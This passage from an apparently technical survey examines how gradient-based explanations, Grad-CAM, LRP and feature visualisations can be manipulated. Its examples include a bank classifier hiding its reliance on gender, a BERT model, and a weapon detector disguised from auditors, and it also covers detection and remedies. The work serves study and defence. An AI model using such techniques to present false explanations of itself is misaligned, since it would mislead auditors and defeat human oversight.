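| | LRP | 99.9 (−2.0) | 63.3 (−2.7) | 51.9 (−1.6) |
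| Swap elephant and fire engine | Grad-CAM | 1.0 (−1.2) | 76.0 (−0.2) | 4.0 (−2.7) |
| | LRP | 94.5 (−1.1) | 34.0 (−1.4) | 0.0 (−2.5) |

The success rates depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues set, so the comparison between rows is rough, but the main result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The original accuracies were 72 to 76 per cent, and most manipulations lowered accuracy by two percentage points or less. Uninformative maps were easy to produce, while a specific false map was much harder, at least on DenseNet121.

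Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new map correct. They used a DenseNet121 whose most relevant pixels they had suppressed in the Grad-CAM map, altered image regions in order of relevance, and recorded how far the class score fell. Ordering the regions by the original network's map lowered the scores of the original and manipulated networks almost identically. Ordering them by the manipulated map lowered the scores less than a random order did. The manipulated network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, although its map now highlighted other parts.

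They also trained a network to predict income from census records. LRP at first assigned high relevance to race and sex, and further training removed this relevance with essentially no change in accuracy.

These experiments don't isolate the freedom in normal directions. The loss rewarded correct labels rather than unchanged outputs, so the networks could also change their behaviour on the data.

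### Training a network to show the number 42

Anders and colleagues wanted the outputs themselves to stay the same. They started from a trained classifier g and adjusted a copy g̃ to minimise

Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − g̃(xᵢ)‖² + γ Σᵢ ‖h̃(xᵢ) − h‖²

where the sums run over the training images xᵢ, h̃(xᵢ) is the copy's explanation, h is the target explanation and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The target was a picture of the number 42, the same for every image. They used small four-layer convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and the larger VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

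The copies showed the 42 on test images as well as on training images. Its structural similarity to the target was about 0.8. This index compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Explanation method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
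| Input × gradient | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and colleagues also report that a single manipulated model showed the 42 under all three gradient-based methods. But their tables list a separate accuracy for each method, so it isn't clear which figures belong to that model. The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients, but training on the explanations directly was enough to control its explanations too.

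They describe the change in accuracy as about 0.2 per cent, which fits the two simpler datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the drops range from 0.39 to 0.94 percentage points. The test set has 10,000 images, so the drop of 0.70 for the gradient method means at least 70 images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. The mean squared difference between the two networks' output probabilities was about 0.0012 on MNIST, 0.0001 on FashionMNIST and 0.0084 on CIFAR-10. The square root of the CIFAR-10 figure is about 0.09, a noticeable difference for a probability. This average could come from small changes on most images or large changes on a few.

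The two networks therefore agree only approximately on the data, whereas the theorem assumes exact agreement. The loss also compares their outputs only at isolated training images, so the tangential part of the gradient can still change. Most of the change nevertheless seems to lie in normal directions, because the two networks' maps look alike without their normal parts.

The way Anders and colleagues displayed the maps probably helped. They took absolute values, summed them over the colour channels and rescaled each map to sum to 1, so the signs of the entries and the overall steepness of the classifier could change without affecting the displayed map.

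### Language models and larger vision models

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, got a similar result for text without retraining the original model. They adapted the language model BERT to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then trained a second, smaller network that gives every class nearly the same score but has a steep gradient at chosen words, and added its outputs to BERT's. The second network hardly affects the predicted class, but its gradient dominates that of the combined model. The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99 per cent of the reviews.

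The gradient-based score gave the first word of a review the highest relevance in 8.3 per cent of reviews before the manipulation and 99.5 per cent after it. SmoothGrad was affected almost as much (7.9 to 98.3 per cent), but integrated gradients barely changed (2.2 to 2.8 per cent).

Completeness may explain this, because it requires the second network's integrated-gradients scores to add up to the change in its own output between the baseline and the input. If that output is nearly constant, any large scores must cancel each other out. But this protection is limited. When Wang and colleagues first trained BERT to have small gradients, integrated gradients picked the first word in 47.8 per cent of reviews.

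SmoothGrad did better in an experiment by Heo and colleagues. They could make VGG19 produce a convincing false SmoothGrad map only by letting its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores) fall by about 10 percentage points. Averaging over noise presumably helps only when the false slope covers a region narrower than the noise.

Wang and colleagues also built a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians based on their biographies, and trained it on data with a strong gender imbalance. The manipulation cut the average relevance of gender pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006 under the gradient method. Under integrated gradients, it stayed roughly the same, at 0.021 before and 0.023 after.

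Related evidence for larger vision models comes from feature visualisation, a different kind of explanation. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase the activation of one unit or direction in the network. The final image is supposed to show what that unit or direction detects. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, trained networks so that this process ends at an image of their choice. The process passes through synthetic images far from natural photographs, so they could change the activations there and leave those on real images mostly intact.

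On ResNet50, they made the visualisation of the wolf-spider class resemble a Dalmatian, which lowered accuracy from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent. They also trained a weapon detector built on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor could have noticed this flaw by visualising a direction in the network, which produced an image of a rifle. They then manipulated the model so that visualising the same direction produced a penguin, although the direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly.

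Larger networks lost less accuracy when manipulated. Among 16 versions of the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy and the widest between 2 and 5. This suggests that bigger networks can change their behaviour more off the data without disturbing it on the data, though it isn't direct evidence about input gradients.

### Noise as a test for manipulation

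With the multiple of 1,000, the bank's logit jumps by one point when the recorded tax is off by 0.001. An auditor can look for such jumps by adding small random errors to real inputs and measuring how much the logit changes.

If every feature gets independent noise of standard deviation σ, the change in the logit has, to first order, a standard deviation of

σ‖∇g‖

so the test measures the length of the gradient. For σ = 0.001, this is 0.0009 for the bank's original logit and 1.08 for the manipulated one. The second figure is larger than the whole effect of income in the original model, so the auditor would hardly need the original for comparison.

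The test is much weaker for images, where a convincing false gradient can have a norm as small as the original's. Noise then changes both networks' logits by the same typical amount. We can't tell from the similarity figures of Anders and colleagues whether their networks became steeper, because they rescaled all the maps.

A steep gradient doesn't prove manipulation either, because an honestly trained network can be steep in normal directions. The auditor would need to know how steep similar networks usually are.

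The size of the noise also affects what the test detects. A steep but shallow ripple, like the sine term in the previous section, is noticeable only under very small noise. Testing several noise levels would catch some of these cases. The test requires access to the logits. An auditor who sees only whether the bank approves or rejects each application can detect a jump only when it moves an applicant across the threshold.

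Heo and colleagues added noise to the network's weights instead of its inputs. As they increased the noise, the accuracy of a manipulated ResNet50 fell much as the original's did, and the false maps persisted. Wang and colleagues think their manipulation is difficult to spot by inspecting the weights. Further training might remove it, but would also change the model, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a new explanation exposed a manipulation or just reflected the new training.

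### Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

The pixel experiment of Heo and colleagues suggests a more useful test, which doesn't require the original network. If changing the pixels marked as important affects the score less than changing random ones, the map is faulty.

However, the altered images usually lie off the data submanifold, where the model's owner can also control the outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in two methods that explain a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of an input. They built classifiers that make discriminatory predictions on real records but innocuous ones on altered copies. The manipulation worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

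*AXE*, a test introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), avoids off-data queries. It builds a nearest-neighbour classifier from the features an explanation ranks as important, then checks how well that classifier predicts the model's outputs on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates Slack and colleagues' manipulation and reports that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the others.

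In the loan example, a test of this kind should expose the bank. Two applicants with the same income and tax but different genders get very different scores, so the financial features alone predict the scores poorly. However, the test could not distinguish gender from a form of address that always matches it, because the two features carry the same information on the data. I expect a similar difficulty with images, where neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information.

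For feature visualisation, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real images that activate a unit most strongly. They compared the weapon detector's top 100 images before and after the manipulation. Of the images in the two sets combined, 84 per cent appeared in both, and none showed a penguin. This check works because their training deliberately preserved the activations on real images. It also needs labelled test images.

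### Fairwashed surrogate models

Much of the research on detecting fairwashing concerns surrogate models rather than gradients. A surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates a complex one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which both models give the same output.

High fidelity is poor evidence that an explanation is honest. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built surrogate models that were at most half as unfair as the models they were meant to explain. The surrogates still agreed with the originals on more than 90 per cent of cases for three of four datasets, and on more than 81 per cent for the fourth, which contained criminal records. Fidelity was comparable for people outside the group the surrogates were designed for, so checking it on a fresh sample wouldn't reveal the problem.

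*Washing The Unwashable* proposes comparing the surrogate's fidelity between subgroups instead. A surrogate that hides discrimination has to differ from the original model somewhere, and its errors tend to be uneven across subgroups. In the experiments, the fidelity gap was significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones, even when the adversary knew about the test. But any imperfect surrogate has some gap, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out, and no known method eliminates fairwashing in general. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also describes a case in which a company returns explanations from a fair-looking surrogate, and users would need an impractically large number of queries to notice.

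This test doesn't transfer directly to gradient maps, because a gradient map makes no predictions whose fidelity an auditor could compare between groups. An auditor also can't count on people to spot a false map by eye, because a false explanation can be more plausible than a 42 on every photograph. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered Grad-CAM explanations of text classifiers and found, in an experiment with 200 participants, that the altered versions could fool people. They also found that basic knowledge of the model is enough to detect some inconsistencies automatically.

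Wang and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods that are as different as possible. Their manipulation would not affect LIME or SHAP, which do not use gradients. They leave open whether a single model could mislead every method at once.

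## Two other ways to change an explanation: shifted logits and altered inputs

The manipulations described so far change how a classifier behaves away from the data. An explanation can also change while every prediction stays the same if the classifier's owner adds the same function to all of its logits, or if someone slightly alters the input. Both effects occur even when the data fill the whole input space, so knowing the data manifold isn't enough to prevent them.

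### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax gives class i, with logit zᵢ, the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number s to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(s), which cancels. The number can differ between inputs, so s can be any function s(x). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this leaves the probabilities unchanged at every possible input but adds ∇s to the gradient of every logit. A manipulation that relies on the data manifold preserves the outputs only on the data, so an auditor could find it by comparing the original and manipulated classifiers at inputs away from the data, whereas comparing probabilities would not reveal shifted logits at any input.

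Suppose that the bank's classifier has one logit for approval, 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and one for rejection, which is always 0. The bank now adds s = 5 × income − 0.9 × gender to both. For a man and a woman who each have half the highest income, the results are:

| Applicant | Logits | Approval | Rejection | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Original | 0.95 | 0 | 0.72 |
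| Man | Shifted | 2.55 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| Woman | Original | −0.85 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Woman | Shifted | 2.55 | 3.40 | 0.30 |

The new approval logit is 5.1 × income, so its gradient is (0, 5.1, 0), and the gender component is zero. Using the tax relation, the bank could make the weight on gender small compared with the others but could not remove it.

Gender still appears in the rejection logit. With a linear shift, it must appear in at least one of the two logits, because their difference still gives gender a weight of 0.9. A nonlinear shift can keep gender out of whichever logit is largest. If the owner adds t(x) − max(z₁, …, z_K) to every logit, the largest logit becomes exactly t(x), for any function t. The explanation of the predicted class is then ∇t. To display a fixed picture h, the owner sets t(x) = h · x, and the explanation matches h exactly, including in the tangent directions.

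Shifting the logit of a single-logit classifier, like the bank's in the earlier examples, always changes the probability p, because the logit equals log(p/(1 − p)).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, shifted the logits of a VGG19 network without any training. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but the probability maps would stay the same for any image, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities.

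Further training would not remove the shift, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Its derivative with respect to s is therefore zero, and the network's weights receive the same updates as before. For the same reason, Lerma and Lucas think such a shift could also arise by accident.

### Explaining probabilities instead of logits

Any explanation that depends only on the probabilities is immune to this effect. A difference between two logits qualifies, because s cancels in zᵢ − zⱼ. So does a log-probability, whose gradient is

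∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ)

In the loan example, the gradient of the log-probability of approval is (1 − p) × (0.9, 0.1, 0) both before and after the shift, where p is the probability of approval. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar formula for Grad-CAM. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes, so a shift common to all the logits cancels.

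For confident predictions, log-probabilities have tiny gradients, just as probabilities do. The term with j = i is zero, so the remaining weights add up to only 1 − pᵢ, which is 0.001 for a prediction with 99.9 per cent confidence. But for a plain gradient this affects only the length of the vector. The probability, the log-probability and the log-odds log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) have gradients that point in exactly the same direction:

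∇pᵢ = pᵢ ∇ log pᵢ  and  ∇ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = ∇ log pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

After rescaling, all three give the same map, and the gradient of the log-odds does not shrink as confidence grows. The choice matters more for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because they average gradients over many inputs, and the factors pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ vary from input to input. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends probabilities for integrated gradients, says logits may work better for Grad-CAM because of vanishing gradients, and suggests log-probabilities as a third option.

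Projecting the explanation onto the tangent space does not help, because s can vary along the data. The shifted approval logit has the gradient (0, 5.1, 0), whose tangential part, (0, 4.40, 1.76), still has no weight on gender. This is consistent with the earlier result that a function's values on S determine the tangential part of its gradient, because the shift changes the logit's values on S and preserves only the probabilities.

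Using log-probabilities does not protect against manipulation off the data. If the bank adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the approval logit alone, the probabilities stay the same for real applicants, but the gradient of the log-probability changes. An auditor worried about both effects would need to project the gradient of a log-probability or of the log-odds.

The labels do not constrain the common part of the logits, yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often look like the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains an implicit model of the images. If we read exp(zᵢ(x)) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class i, then ∇zᵢ gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical of class i. Adding s(x) to every logit multiplies these densities by exp(s(x)) without changing the probability of any class given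 the image. The logit gradient therefore mixes information about the classification with information about which images are common.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that pulls the implicit density towards the real one, and another network with a term that pushes the two apart. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced these pixels with the image's mean value, and measured how well an ordinary network could still classify the result. The gradients of the network with the better density identified unimportant pixels more successfully than the ordinary network's gradients did, and those of the network with the worse density did worst. However, training for a better density lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce a good implicit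 density at all.

They advise avoiding logit gradients where possible. They also warn against judging explanations by how far a logit falls when someone deletes pixels, since a shift shared by all the logits changes that number too. The fall in probability or accuracy is a safer measure.

### Altering the image

Someone without access to the classifier can still change its explanation by changing the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They adjusted each image step by step to make its explanation as different as possible, changing no pixel value by more than 8, presumably on the usual 0–255 scale. They kept only versions with the same predicted label.

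Even random changes of this size disturbed the maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a reference input). For each method, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. In one photograph, they moved the relevance from a lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

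Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made an image's explanation match a target of their choice. For each of six methods, they drew 100 random images from ImageNet and explained the predictions of a VGG16 network. The methods were the gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation (which blocks negative values on the way back through the network) and pattern attribution (which multiplies the weights by learned patterns). The target for each image was the explanation of a second random image. They then adjusted the first image x to minimise

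‖h(x + δ) − h‖² + γ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where δ is the change to the image, h(x + δ) is the resulting explanation, h is the target and g here stands for the network's whole output. This is almost the loss that Anders and colleagues used to train their manipulated networks, except that the image varies and the weights stay fixed.

One technical obstacle is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each piece, so gradient descent gets no hint about how to change it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function

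softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They tested the finished images on the original ReLU network. A photograph of a dog, for instance, now had the explanation of a cat picture. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, and the changes to the images were hardly visible. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001. They got comparable results for the gradient on three other network architectures, and for LRP on CIFAR-10.

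As Ghorbani and colleagues stress, each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own input. That sensitivity changes abruptly between two inputs that look the same to us, so the explanation method is not necessarily at fault.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

A network with two ReLU units shows how this happens. Let g = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). At the point (1, 0.001), both units are on and the gradient is (1, 1). At (1.001, −0.001), the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 0). The output is 1.001 at both points, but the second feature's relevance drops to zero.

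The inputs where g = c form a surface of dimension D − 1, which in this example is a line with a kink at x₂ = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface because g doesn't change along the surface, so the gradient turns where the surface bends.

Dombrowski and colleagues use this to bound the change in an explanation. Let m(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let κ be the largest curvature of the equal-output surface near x, that is, the highest rate at which m turns per unit of distance. If y is another point on the same surface, then

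‖m(x) − m(y)‖ ≤ κ · dist(x, y) ≤ βC · dist(x, y)

where dist(x, y) is the length of the shortest path from x to y within the surface. On a strongly curved surface this path can be much longer than the straight line, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations.

The second inequality applies to softplus networks. The curvature in any direction is the second derivative of g in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. By the chain rule, every term in the second derivatives of g contains one second derivative of a softplus function, which is at most β/4. The other factors are weights and first derivatives of softplus functions, which are at most 1. The constant C combines the weights with a lower bound on the gradient's length. For a ReLU network β is infinite, so the inequality doesn't limit the change.

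Replacing the ReLUs in the two-unit network with softplus functions (β = 10) spreads the kink over a wide region. Crossing from x₂ = 0.001 to −0.001 then changes the relevance of the second feature by at most (10/4) × 0.002 = 0.005, instead of by 1. In a deep network, C is a sum of products of the weight norms of all layers and can be very large. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects robustness than for certifying a particular explanation.

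The normal of an equal-output surface is different from the normal directions of the data manifold, though the two are easy to confuse. At each point, the equal-output surface has a single normal direction, given by the gradient. The data manifold has D − d normal directions, which depend only on the data. For the bank's original logit, the equal-output surfaces are planes perpendicular to (0.9, 0.1, 0), while the applicants lie in a plane perpendicular to (0, 0.4, −1). The gradient is therefore normal to the equal-output planes but almost entirely tangent to the applicants' plane.

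### Making explanations less sensitive to the input

Since the bound grows with β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing explanations from a copy of the network that uses softplus functions with β around 1 instead of ReLUs. The original network still makes the predictions. For manipulated images, lowering β gradually brought back the original explanation. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

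Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad are closely related. The gradient of a single ReLU unit max(0, w · x) is w when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Averaging this gradient over noisy inputs gives w times the probability that the unit is on. For noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus function. The equivalence holds only for one layer, though the two methods' maps also look similar for deep networks. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

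An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images and found that both smoothing methods were still much harder to manipulate than the plain gradient.

The drawback is that the smoothed copy is a different function from the classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports that such a replacement reduced a ResNet50's accuracy on Imagenette from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance level for the dataset's ten classes. The copy's explanations were extremely stable, but they are probably of little use for understanding the original network's decisions. A larger β would presumably keep the copy closer to the original but provide less protection.

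In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) reduce the curvature during training instead, so the explained network is also the deployed one. They combine softplus units, weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and a penalty on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of g. Computing H in full would take one backward pass per pixel. But if v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the average of ‖Hv‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of H. Since Hv is the gradient of v · ∇g(x), each random v takes only two backward passes.

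They trained networks on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, and calculated the correlation between the explanations before and after:

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
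| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell only slightly at moderate settings and more at strong ones. The improvement is large, but random noise is a mild test, and these figures don't measure the networks' robustness to changes optimised to alter the explanation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did test optimised changes. For each image, they searched for the small alteration that turned the explanation furthest, with a penalty for changing the output. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the direction of the explanation stays the same and at most 2. Leaving the penalty aside, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees and a score of 0.10 to about 6 degrees. They compared seven ways of training a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette:

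| Remedy | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
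| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Adversarial training adds images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the last remedy, a large learning rate, which adds no term to the loss. A learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable moves the network towards weights around which the loss is flat. They prove that this also lowers the largest curvature with respect to the input, under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged. A large learning rate did about as well as penalising the input gradient, and the penalty made training roughly four times slower.

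The experiments explained log-probabilities rather than logits, so adding the same amount to every logit would not change the results. The ResNet50's sensitivity scores vary greatly between images. The experiments used only networks trained from scratch on a small dataset, so it is an open question whether the effect holds for large pretrained models. The effect did not appear in explanations that use a transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients.

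Other training methods target particular properties of an explanation. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to keep the ranking of features stable. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise differences between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and an altered version of it. They point out that a map can be perfectly stable even when the network relies on irrelevant parts of the image, so they add a term that favours meaningful regions.

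### A constant slope survives smoothing

These remedies limit how quickly the gradient changes direction as the input moves, but a classifier's owner can change the explanation by adding a constant slope in a normal direction, which shifts the gradient equally at every input. With the bank's multiple of 1,000, the gradient is (0.9, 400.1, −1000) everywhere. The equal-output surfaces are flat, so altering an application can't change the explanation. SmoothGrad averages identical gradients and returns the same vector. Replacing ReLUs with softplus functions doesn't affect a linear term, and the term's second derivatives are zero, so it adds nothing to a penalty on the Hessian.

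Adding a linear term to a nonlinear classifier can make its explanations look more robust. The term doesn't change the second derivatives, but it can make the gradient much longer. The curvature κ is a second derivative divided by the gradient's length, so if the gradient becomes ten times as long, the limit on κ falls by a factor of ten. The manipulated classifier could therefore score better than the original on a test with altered inputs.

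Weight decay and a penalty on the input gradient limit the slope itself, but they work during training, which the classifier's owner controls. An auditor who receives the finished model can only smooth its explanations.

Smoothing does help against the sine ripple from the earlier discussion of noise, τ sin(at/τ), where t is the distance from S and a is the slope on S. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ reduces the average slope on S to

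a · exp(−a²σ²/2τ²)

This is at most about 0.61 τ/σ, however large a is. A slope of ten times τ/σ shrinks almost to zero, while a slope of a tenth of τ/σ barely changes.

On a curved data manifold, the added slope must turn with the normal directions, so it can't be exactly constant. In the unit-circle example, the term c(r − 1) has an outward slope of c, and its second derivative in the tangent direction is also c. If the owner agreed to use a Hessian penalty, a strong enough one would therefore discourage a large c. SmoothGrad would remove the slope only with noise comparable to the circle's radius, because smaller noise reaches only points where the outward direction is nearly the same.

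## Projecting explanations onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues propose to protect explanations by deleting the part that a classifier's owner can choose freely. Instead of the gradient ∇g(x), they report

P∇g(x)

where P is the projector onto the tangent space at the data point x. They call this a tangent-space-projected explanation.

If two classifiers g and g̃ agree everywhere on the data manifold S, their projected explanations are identical. The difference f = g − g̃ is zero on S, so the tangential part of its gradient, P∇f(x), is zero too, and therefore P∇g(x) = P∇g̃(x).

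The projected explanation is also the gradient of a different function. Let π(x) again be the point of S nearest to x. The derivative of π at a point of S is P, so the function g(π(x)) has the gradient P∇g(x) there. This function moves an input onto S before classifying it, so it depends only on the values of g on S.

In the loan example, the gradient with respect to gender, income and tax is (0.9, 0.1, 0) for the original model and (0.9, 400.1, −1000) for the manipulated one. An applicant's income and tax can only change together, in the direction (1, 0.4). The manipulated model's slope in this direction is 400.1 − 0.4 × 1000 = 0.1, the same as the original model's. Dividing this slope by 1² + 0.4² = 1.16 and multiplying by (1, 0.4) gives (0.086, 0.034), so the projected explanation of both models is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Gender accounts for 88 per cent of the projected explanation, compared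 with 0.06 per cent of the manipulated gradient.

For input × gradient, the gradient has to be projected before it is multiplied by the feature values, because the multiplication mixes tangential and normal parts. LRP has no separate gradient to project, so Anders and colleagues derive a modified projector with entries (xᵢ/xⱼ)Pᵢⱼ, which has the same effect for ε-LRP in ReLU networks as long as no feature is zero. In their experiments, however, the ordinary projector made LRP more robust. Integrated gradients is harder to protect because its integration path leaves the data submanifold.

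### Estimating the tangent space from data

The bank's tangent space follows from the tax rule. For images, nobody has such a rule, so Anders and colleagues estimate the tangent space from examples. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fit a plane to similar images:

1. Rescale the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and find the training images nearest to x.
2. Find the 30-dimensional plane that lies closest to x and these neighbours.
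3. Choose 30 perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q₃₀ that span the plane, and set P = Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ.

They chose 30 dimensions by checking how well such planes reconstruct the images, using 200 neighbours for each FashionMNIST image.

This doesn't work on CIFAR-10, where even the nearest neighbours of a photograph are not small variations of it, so Anders and colleagues train an autoencoder for each class. Each encoder compresses an image x into a list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. The decoder's Jacobian contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every entry of z, so it describes how the image responds to small changes in z. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular image directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered by how strongly z moves the image along them. They keep as many of the strongest directions as a good reconstruction needs and set P =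 Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ. The whole procedure took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 GPUs.

The method would be exact for a perfect autoencoder, which reconstructs every point of S and whose decoder never produces a point off S. Differentiating decoder(encoder(x)) = x along S shows that every tangent vector is the Jacobian times some change in z. Since the decoder's outputs stay on S, the Jacobian produces only tangent vectors. Anders and colleagues say they have no proof for imperfect autoencoders. Their autoencoder is a VQ-VAE, which rounds the encoder's output to entries of a learned codebook. The decoder's derivative therefore describes how its output changes under small departures from the codebook, but the decoder was trained only on codebook entries.

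### Attacks on raw and projected explanations

Anders and colleagues first applied the projection to networks they had trained to produce explanations showing the number 42. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar and also scored as similar on numerical measures. The projected maps looked less noisy than the raw ones, but this is weak evidence that they are good explanations. Bordt and colleagues note that the tangential part always looks structured, even when they start from random attributions.

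An adversary who knows about the projection can attack it directly. Anders and colleagues tried this by replacing the raw explanation in the manipulation loss with the projected one. On FashionMNIST, with the weighting γ = 4 that they used in all their other manipulations, the projected maps resembled the target 42 far less than the manipulated raw maps did. This remained true at γ = 9, which weights resemblance to the target more than twice as heavily.

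The choice of target probably made this test too easy. A projected explanation lies in the tangent space, so its cosine similarity to a target h can't exceed ‖Ph‖/‖h‖. For a target unrelated to the image, this bound is about √(30/784), or 0.2. Even an adversary with complete control over the tangential part could show only a faint 42, although displaying absolute values loosens the limit somewhat. A low similarity to the 42 therefore doesn't show that the projected map stayed the same. A target inside the tangent space, such as a thicker stroke of the same digit, would have been a harder test.

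### A small tilt and a steep slope

Suppose the bank's auditor believes the tax rate is 0.401 instead of 0.4. The estimated direction of income and tax is then (1, 0.401), and the manipulated model's slope along it is 400.1 − 401 = −0.9. The projected explanation becomes (0.9, −0.78, −0.31). Income now appears to count against the applicant, and gender's share falls to 45 per cent. The original model's projected explanation hardly changes.

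The wrong tax rate tilts the estimated plane by only 0.05 degrees, but the normal slope is about 1,077, which magnifies the error. In general, if P̂ is the estimated projector, the error in the projected explanation is

‖P̂∇g − P∇g‖ ≤ ‖P̂ − P‖ · ‖∇g‖

where ‖P̂ − P‖ is the sine of the largest angle between the two tangent spaces. The owner can exploit any fixed tilt by making the model steeper. With a multiple of 1,000,000 in place of 1,000, the projected explanation at the wrong tax rate is (0.9, −861, −345), and gender's share drops to 0.07 per cent. That is almost exactly what the bank achieved against the raw gradient.

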